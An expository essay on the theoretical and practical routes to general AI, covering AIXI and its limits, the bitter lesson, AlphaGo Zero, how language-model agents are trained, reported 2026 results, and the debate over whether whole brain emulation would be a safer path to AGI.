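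Υ(*π*) = Σ(*μ*) 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

Here *μ* is an environment, *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. AIXI is defined so that it has the highest possible score.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They suggest that humans might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

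This standard is very different from a comparison with human adults. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to the score, so being good or bad at any one complicated human task makes almost no difference. The greater weight on simple environments is also an assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for weighting them this way.

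### The choice of reference machine

No agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, if the average uses AIXI's own weights for those environments. For years Hutter and others expected to prove stronger results that did not depend on those weights, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI's optimality depends heavily on them.

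The device with two buttons can illustrate their main argument. Add a program D, in which left pays 4 points but one press of the right button stops all payments forever. Suppose the reference machine happens to express D in one bit, which gives it a weight of 1/2. With *n* presses remaining, trying the right button now earns an average of about 2*n* − 1.2 points, while always pressing left earns 4*n*. The agent will therefore never press right, however many presses remain. Pressing left can't show that D is false, because A, B and D all predict the same 4 points.

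Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable course of action, as long as the expected rewards do not fall too close to zero. For example, an agent that earns a point for each correctly predicted bit could get stuck predicting only a third correctly, which is worse than guessing. The measure of intelligence has the same weakness, since with the right machine an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum.

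Another supposed merit of AIXI was that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, because for any behaviour there are environments that give more reward for it than for any other.

It seems reasonable to reply that these reference machines are contrived, but nobody has found a mathematical definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate into a standard machine still means choosing the standard. The choice matters much less for prediction alone, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent's mistaken beliefs, however, can stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

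Adding more exploration helps. In one method, mentioned in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent sometimes picks a single plausible explanation and acts as if it were true. But an agent that must eventually test everything will also test things it has good reason to think are disastrous.

### What AIXI would cost

Nobody can run AIXI, even on an arbitrarily large computer. Applying the formula requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's history, and some programs run for a very long time without producing anything. No general method can determine whether such a program will ever produce its next output. A computer can get closer to AIXI's choice by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell how close it has come.

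Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. It is computable but far too slow to use. There are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and the agent would have to run all of them in every cycle.

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can reason about themselves and each other, but it does not make the calculation practical.

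### The Monte Carlo approximation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. They replaced its two computationally demanding parts with methods that need less computation.

The agent learns using context tree weighting, a method from data compression. This method considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in most of the tests, instead of considering all programs. It gives simpler rules more weight, as Solomonoff's method does, and can combine an enormous number of them exactly. To plan, the agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of examining them all.

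The same agent learned eight small problems without knowing the rules, and came close to the best possible score on each. The problems included mazes, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. The agent needed a lot of practice for such simple games. Tic-tac-toe took 500,000 cycles, and a poker game with a three-card deck took five million.

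The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. A complete search would have been impossible. The agent chose from four moves and received 24 bits in each cycle, so looking just four cycles ahead could mean considering 2¹⁰⁴ futures.

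Veness and colleagues name two main limits. The agent does badly if short rules about recent bits can't predict the environment, so they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Unlike the agent with two buttons, it also can't calculate when exploring is worthwhile, because that would take too much computation. They had to make it act at random instead, almost all the time at first and less often later.

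In 2012 Hutter hoped that a variant of this agent would learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s. Three years later DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen, but it used a deep neural network instead of context trees. Legg, Veness and David Silver, who had also helped create the Monte Carlo agent, worked on it. The program estimated the future reward of each action without first building a model of the game. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has since defined a universal agent that works in a similar way.

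### Trained networks as approximate Solomonoff predictors

The theory has a closer connection with language models, because they learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Prediction and compression are mathematically almost the same task. A standard coding method can store a symbol in one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, but needs ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. In 2006 Hutter started a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, reasoning that a program would need to understand the text to compress it very well.

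*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tests whether this ability extends beyond text by using language models to compress images and sound. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed both better than the specialised formats PNG and FLAC. The result for sound has not held up well in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), which repeats the method with two Llama 2 models on more kinds of recordings. FLAC compresses most of them better. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language models about fourfold. The comparison also leaves out the size of the model, which is several gigabytes and which Solomonoff's method would count in full.

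Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach networks Solomonoff's method more directly. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, this would produce Solomonoff's predictor. In practice, larger networks did better, and some of what they learned transferred to other tasks, such as reversing strings. On a simpler type of data, the largest transformer almost exactly matched context tree weighting, the best possible predictor for that data. But the transformers had trained on sequences of 256 symbols and failed on sequences of 1,024. This suggests they had not found the underlying programs, which they could have kept running to predict the longer sequences.

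A network that closely matches Solomonoff's predictor on average can still be far from it in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction (2026)* proves a limit on the error. In an environment of weight *w*, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about log(1/*w*), and an approximation that is worse by *η* on average can add up to about *η*/*w* to that. If *w* is 2⁻²⁰ and *η* is 0.01, the limit for the ideal predictor is about 14, while the limit on the added error is over 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for low-weight environments, which the training data seldom include.

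*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) provides more direct evidence that language models do not always find the program behind a pattern. It asked models to write a short program that would reproduce a given sequence. On artificial sequences with clear patterns, GPT-4o failed 45 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 failed 66 percent of the time. Models have become much better programmers since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. Still, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that transformers and Solomonoff's method have no general mathematical equivalence. They are much more similar in purpose than in how they work.

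### What AIXI shows about feasibility

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, says that nobody has derived a practical algorithm from AIXI that scales, and that the theory is not the main force behind modern AI. The report compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build one. It also says the theory gives some support to the current method of training a large predictor on varied data and then adding planning, but calls the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

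AIXI defines general intelligence without reference to the human mind, which answers the objection to de novo AI that no one could do so. If the world is computable, as whole brain emulation also assumes, a one-line formula describes an agent that can learn to predict the consequences of its own actions in any environment. The formula doesn't refer to neurons, emotions or concepts borrowed from people. Leike and Hutter's results weaken the claim that this agent is the best possible, but they don't show that a good agent needs anything from the brain.

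The formula is much weaker evidence that anyone can build such a machine. No finite amount of power would be enough to run AIXI, whereas the human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts but gives engineers no specification to follow. A practical system has to save computation by assuming a lot about its environment. Evolution built such assumptions into the brain. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that language models get theirs from books, code and conversations that people wrote about things that matter to them, whereas random programs seldom produce anything resembling a human task. Practical approximations of AIXI may therefore owe more to human minds than the theory does.

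## Large-scale machine learning and the systems of 2026

Companies made the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training very large neural networks, first on text and then on tasks, with more and more computing power. They did not derive these systems from a scanned brain, a theory of the cortex or a mathematical definition such as AIXI.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for working this way is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which improved for a while and then stalled. A method that used much more computation and much less human knowledge then overtook these programs.

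In chess, most researchers tried to capture how good players think, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical systems outperformed those based on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, whereas modern networks learn from examples what to look for.

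Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computing power, which researchers ignore when they plan each project as if computers will not improve. On a fixed computer, expert knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, the most successful methods are those that can use all the computing power available, and Sutton names two of them, search and learning.

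In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", such as a chess master's rules of thumb. This warning does not apply to whole brain emulation, which copies the parts of a brain without a theory of how it thinks. The lesson does suggest that emulation has a drawback, because extra computing power can give a learning system new abilities but mainly makes a finished emulation run faster. The lesson is also compatible with some brain-inspired AI. Sutton says modern vision networks have kept very few built-in ideas, and one of them, convolution, is the arrangement Fukushima based on the cat's visual cortex.

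Ideas about human thinking can still help when computing power is scarce. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without neural networks that follows three principles from cognitive science. It solved 13 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The best entry in the 2026 contest scored 91 percent on a private set, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Sutton would expect both results, since he accepts in his essay that human knowledge always helps in the short term.

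### AlphaGo with and without human games

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison, because DeepMind built some programs that learned from human games and one that did not. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind had trained one of its networks to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. A second network estimated who was winning, and the program used both networks to search through possible continuations.

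*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, mostly along lines that the network rates highly. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After the game, a training program adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the results of the search and its estimates come closer to the outcome of the game. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

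After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI processors while its opponent used 48.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of ignoring human games, because DeepMind had also improved the network. Silver and colleagues found that using a newer type of network and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent. It used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and some handmade features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Search mattered even more than the training data. The larger network was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the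 AlphaGo of 2015.

AlphaGo Zero still had built-in knowledge of the rules, the scoring, and the board's shape and symmetries. The rules are especially valuable because they let a computer play out any position exactly and determine for certain who won. Few tasks outside games and mathematics offer anything like this. The program also needed many games to learn. Somebody who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and the three-day training run used about 27 times as many.

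### How a language model becomes an agent

Nobody has an exact simulator for law or medicine, so the builders of general systems start with what people have written. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict the next one. The network gives every possible token a probability, and its error is larger when it gives the correct token a lower probability. A training program calculates how each parameter affected the error and changes them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A network that can do arithmetic is better at predicting the last line of a calculation, so training favours that ability.

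The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions, so its developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems and writing software. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method scores each attempt by subtracting the average from its reward, which gives +0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. It then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Through this training, models have learned to write long chains of reasoning,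 identify mistakes and start again.

To use the model as an agent, engineers connect it to tools through a program called a harness. The model writes a command, such as a search or a line of code, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, in a loop that can last hours or days. The parameters usually stay the same during this loop, so anything the agent finds out has to remain in its text or in files.

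### What these systems had done by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

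The work took about six weeks. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring divides the number of actions a good first-time human player took by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25 percent for that level.

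When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every game, while the best model scored 0.37 percent. A hand-written strategy raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97 percent on a game the strategy's designers knew, but left it at zero on an unfamiliar one, much as Sutton would have predicted. Later models improved without such a strategy. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that also preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, at 81.2 percent.

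AI also speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

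METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. Human researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. If METR is right, computing power now goes toward some of the research that improves the next models, as well as toward training larger ones.

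### Whether anyone had to understand the brain first

Machines can now find mathematical proofs and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, although neuroscientists can't explain how people do either. For a wide range of abilities, these 2026 results refute the view on which Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta, that engineers had to understand the brain before they could build truly intelligent machines.

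Engineers understand the procedure for training a large model far better than the network it produces, which they can't fully explain. Supporters of whole brain emulation have long presented it as a way to get intelligence without a theory of intelligence, and large-scale training has the same advantage.

The results don't yet settle the question for the full range of human abilities. ARC Prize warns that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI, because the test uses closed environments. Opus 5's gains were also much smaller on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, and it did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public by then.

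Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove great theorems does not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. The most impressive results are indeed in areas where a program can check the answer. But an argument that the remaining abilities depend on knowledge of the brain needs to specify which ones and why. Exploring an unfamiliar game would have been a reasonable candidate in early 2026.

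### What the systems owe to brains and to people

Artificial neurons began as a theory of real ones. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a device that fires if its inputs reach a threshold. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned by changing the strengths of its connections. Even the AlphaGo Zero paper shows this ancestry. Silver and colleagues cite Fukushima for the convolutional layers, and they cite a silicon circuit inspired by the cortex for the rule that each artificial neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

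Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes with a hidden latch and found that they gradually learned to repeat whatever had got them out. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the difference between what they expect and what happens. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on such work when they developed temporal difference learning. Research on animals thus helped computer scientists find the algorithm before anyone recognised it in dopamine neurons.

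These borrowed ideas are few, old and simple, and engineers might have found some of them anyway, since statisticians also use weighted sums. The rest of the design owes less to biology. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends a precise error signal back through every layer, and nobody has shown that the brain does this. The transformer came from research on machine translation in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism, though named after a mental faculty, calculates how much each token should influence the others.

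Large machine learning models make little use of cognitive science, but they depend heavily on human thought. They learn from text that contains people's explanations, arguments, working programs and corrected mistakes.

The dependence was easy to see when models failed. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by two models from the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations might be Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

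### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton does not regard language models as a clear example of the bitter lesson. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson.

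His deeper objection is that predicting text teaches a model what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. Predicting text also involves no goal in the outside world, and Sutton considers having goals the essence of intelligence. In ordinary use, the model receives no signal about whether its answer was right, and it does not change when something unexpected happens.

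Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point, and that reinforcement learning can improve it once it gets some answers right, as with the models that had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He also said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers then find it hard to give up that approach.

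AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master supports Sutton on this last point. But a game of Go between random players always has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. A program that typed random letters and spaces would produce a particular 20-character answer about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts, so reinforcement learning would almost never have a reward to learn from. Imitating people solves this problem.

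The two also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton thinks infants learn by trying things out, without examples of how to move their eyes or hands, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. It matters more than that for AGI, because most of the intellectual tasks that adults do depend on knowledge that other people handed down.

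The results of 2026 weaken part of Sutton's case. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to find a goal and predict the effects of its actions. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan. Those rules are a model of what will happen, although only in a small artificial world. Companies have also moved towards training models through experience, as Sutton wanted, but they still begin with imitation, which he thought was the wrong place to start. His complaint that the models do not learn during use still applies.

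### Training data

By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

One reply is that children also see, hear and touch things. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. At four bytes per token, Llama's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half as much. But this comparison makes the model look more data-efficient relative to a child than it is, because most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason.

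Another reply is that evolution should count as part of the child's training. The genome is too small to contain much knowledge of the world, but it could contain a much better learning method, which Flourish and Astera hope to find.

The comparison changes after training. GPT-6 Astra and the human players both started the ARC-AGI-3 games with a great deal of earlier experience and no instructions, and Astra usually needed fewer actions. A company also has to train a model only once and can then make as many copies as its computers can run, while every child has to start again. Sutton himself thinks copying what one machine has learned would be a huge saving.

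The gap in training data is good evidence that the brain has a better way of learning from little data. It is weaker evidence that de novo AI can't work, because the text needed to train it already exists. The gap matters most in fields with few written records and no automatic way to check answers, where companies can't collect enough examples or generate them by reinforcement learning.

### Energy

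A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 processor can draw 700 watts. Energy comparisons often set the training of a model against the everyday use of a brain, so the table separates training from use.

| Activity | Energy (kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| A human brain for 20 years | 3,500 |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, processors only | 21.6 million |
| A human brain for 43 seconds | 0.00024 |
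| A median text request to Google's Gemini in 2025 | 0.00024 |
| An emulated human brain for one hour on 34,000 H100s | 23,800 |

The training figure is based on Meta's statement that the model took 30.8 million processor-hours to train, and the Gemini figure comes from Google. Training used about 6,000 times as much energy as a brain uses while a person grows up. But if the model answered 100 billion requests, training would add about 0.0002 kilowatt-hours to each, roughly doubling the total energy per request.

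A model uses about as much energy to write a short answer as a human brain uses in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer than that to write one. Agents are much less efficient, since they may produce many thousands of words of reasoning for a single task. Alpöge and Claude spent six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. A brain uses only 20 kilowatt-hours in that time, and Claude almost certainly used far more.

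At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for Llama's training would cost about $2.2 million, which a large company can easily afford. Energy use is a much more serious objection to whole brain emulation. If the 34,000 H100s needed to store one emulated person all ran at full power, they would use as much energy in 38 days as all of Llama's training.

### Learning after training

A new employee gradually learns what a client prefers and how the company works. A model can read about these things, but reading doesn't change its parameters, and training it on new material often damages what it learned before. Sutton argues that training in advance can never replace learning on the job, because the world is too big for anyone to anticipate each person's part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory storage among the ten abilities in their definition of AGI, so a system without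 it would not qualify.

A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. The system might keep notes, save its reasoning or search a record of its past actions. There is good evidence that this helps. In the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and scored 7.8 percent. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

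It is unclear how far external memory can make up for weak continual learning over a career, which lasts decades, rather than a short game. Written notes are better for facts and rules than for skills such as hearing that an engine is about to fail. A company can train the next version of its model on what earlier versions encountered, but that takes months and does not give each customer a model that has learned that customer's job. Weak continual learning is therefore a stronger objection than the amount of data or energy these systems use, because people can learn continually and the systems still do it poorly.

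Copying a brain would not necessarily be a quicker solution, because an emulation would have the same weakness until researchers work out the brain's rules of plasticity.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Connell and Livingston's example of the aeroplane, which flies without copying a bird, is also popular with supporters of de novo AI. The analogy is a good answer to the objection about energy. In 2022 a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs less than a kilogram, flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping to eat. Engineers have built nothing of that size that comes close, but airliners still carry hundreds of people across oceans.

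The history of flight also resembles that of neural networks. In both, engineers took a few principles from living things and worked out the rest by experiment. Otto Lilienthal studied storks before building his gliders, and Wilbur Wright watched buzzards keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The Wright brothers then tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

But flying is a single ability, and anybody can see whether a machine has it. Building an AGI is more like building a machine that can do everything a bird does, including landing on a twig and finding its own food. An aeroplane can fly without being able to perch, but a system has to be able to learn new jobs to be an AGI. The Wrights could also measure the lift of a wing directly, while researchers still disagree about what a high score on a machine intelligence test means.

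Roughly speaking, companies train a language model by fitting it to trillions of words of human writing. Engineers don't design aeroplanes by fitting them to records of what birds have done, so the analogy between AI and aeroplanes is also wrong about where the design comes from. The analogy suits AlphaGo Zero much better, because that system learned Go from little more than the rules.

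## The dispute over whether to hurry brain emulation

Some people who worry about the dangers of AGI have proposed funding whole brain emulation so that it arrives before other forms of AGI, or soon after them. They expect an upload to share human values because it would be a copy of a human. Critics reply that emulation will come too late to matter, or that developers of de novo AI would benefit most from the research.

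Anna Salamon set out an early version of the proposal in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon expected that a world with uploads would soon have other kinds of AGI too, because if people can design an AGI, emulated people can design one faster. Salamon thought uploads would probably make that transition safer, but was much less sure that anyone could make emulation come first.

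### When emulation might arrive

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once a project can scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and afford a computer to run it. The level of detail in the emulation varies around the levels that most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured, and the computer budget varies between $1 million and $1 billion. In the scenarios, serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and typically takes another ten. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more.

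If emulation is possible, the median arrival date is 2064. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053, a quarter fall after 2080, and only 2.4 percent fall before 2040. The computer is the last requirement to become available in 56 percent of the scenarios, and the neuroscience is last in 35 percent.

An earlier version of the model used different data on computing costs and gave a median of 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this version made computing costs level off at a fixed minimum, which they nearly reached by about 2040. Computers never became good enough in 51 percent of the earlier version's scenarios, compared with 20 percent in the later one. Sandberg warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses.

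Computing power now looks like less of an obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by a LessWrong user whom the news aggregator PulseAugur names as djbinder, gives a central estimate of about 20,000 H100 processors for a human emulation. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million, which is within Sandberg's largest budget. The estimate assumes a model with five compartments per neuron, and nobody yet knows whether that is enough detail. If it is, the only remaining obstacles are the scanning and the neuroscience.

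Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 review of the field, gives earlier dates in the essay from Asimov Press. If researchers first emulate a brain with under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human. The mouse date looks hard to meet, since researchers expect mapping the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute.

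Schons also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain, built from many people's data, rather than a copy of one person. That would be a problem for anyone who hoped to upload somebody they trust.

### What AI could speed up

In the memo, djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, which would be well before emulation. AGI could then help build an emulation, but some of the laboratory work would still take months.

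| Step | What AI could speed up | What stays physical | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons work and learn | Choosing experiments, replacing some with simulations | Growing neurons, which takes one to three months per batch | 3–12 |
| Testing the method on a mouse | Tracing neurons, building the model | Scanning the brain, comparing the model with living mice | 2–4 |
| Scanning a person | Tracing neurons, correcting errors | Expanding, staining and imaging the tissue | 2–4 |

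The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A model of a mouse brain is of little use until researchers know the rules its neurons follow, and nobody should destroy a human brain to scan it until the method has worked on a mouse. On these figures, the whole process would take at least six months even if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys.

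More money can speed up the imaging but not the chemical processing of the tissue. The laboratory would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would need four or five days of processing. Imaging them all in three months would take 64,000 fast microscopes. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, although a factory could start building more while other teams studied the neurons.

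A superintelligent AI might invent a much better scanner. The memo's author doubts it, because any method has to extract thousands of terabytes of detail from a solid organ, and no known signal can carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. This is the least certain part of the forecast, since it depends on the limits of what such an AI could engineer.

Schons doubts that AI will greatly speed up emulation even before AGI. The work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and much of the necessary skill comes from years of handling tissue.

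### Why an upload might be safer

Eth argues that developing emulation before de novo AGI would be safer. The designers of a de novo AGI would have to work out how to specify values such as fairness and happiness, and how to give the AGI the values they chose. An upload of a decent person would already have those values. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies, much as they do with people. Eth also expects small copying errors to do little harm, because brains tolerate small disturbances.

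A dangerous upload should be easier to stop as well. It would start with roughly human abilities, which billions of people already have, and none of them has taken over the world. The brain's tangled design would also make an upload hard to improve quickly.

Eth combines these points in a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. De novo AI is at the left end, with moderate safety. As designs become more brain-like, they get messier and harder to align, meaning harder to give the intended values, so safety falls to its lowest point at brain-inspired AI. It rises steeply only when the copy is close enough to include human values, and is highest for whole brain emulation. The curve illustrates Eth's argument and is not based on measurements.

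The left side of the curve describes current AI poorly. Eth assumed that programmers would design a de novo AGI from the ground up, making it tidier than a brain, but the leading systems of 2026 are enormous trained networks that their own makers can't fully explain. These systems have also learned a great deal about human values from text, so nobody has to write out a definition of fairness. But they may not act on those values, so Eth's main worry about de novo AI remains.

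Which side is right depends on how accurate an upload has to be. In the memo, djbinder points out that antidepressants change how people respond to emotion, and that a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects thinking. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane". Eth is probably right about fast signalling, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But slow changes are much more sensitive to chemistry, and an upload would need to stay sane for years, which psychological tests on its first day could not show that it would do.

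### Using uploads to make later AI safe

Salamon's main argument is that fast uploads could provide more time to design a safe AGI. If a country is four years ahead of its rivals when it produces the first uploads, and the uploads run 1,000 times faster than people, they have 4,000 years of working time. Researchers could also test an upload in one situation after another, restarting it from the same saved state each time, unless moral objections prevented this.

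The advantage is much smaller if uploads run at the speed estimated in the memo, at most about five times that of a person. A four-year lead would then give 20 years of working time instead of 4,000. At normal speed, the program has to update every neuron once every 100 microseconds, and on 20,000 H100s the calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds. At five times normal speed, each update has to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the processors to exchange spikes. At ten times normal speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation. Better hardware would help, but at over 100 times normal speed, a single message across the network could use up all the time available.

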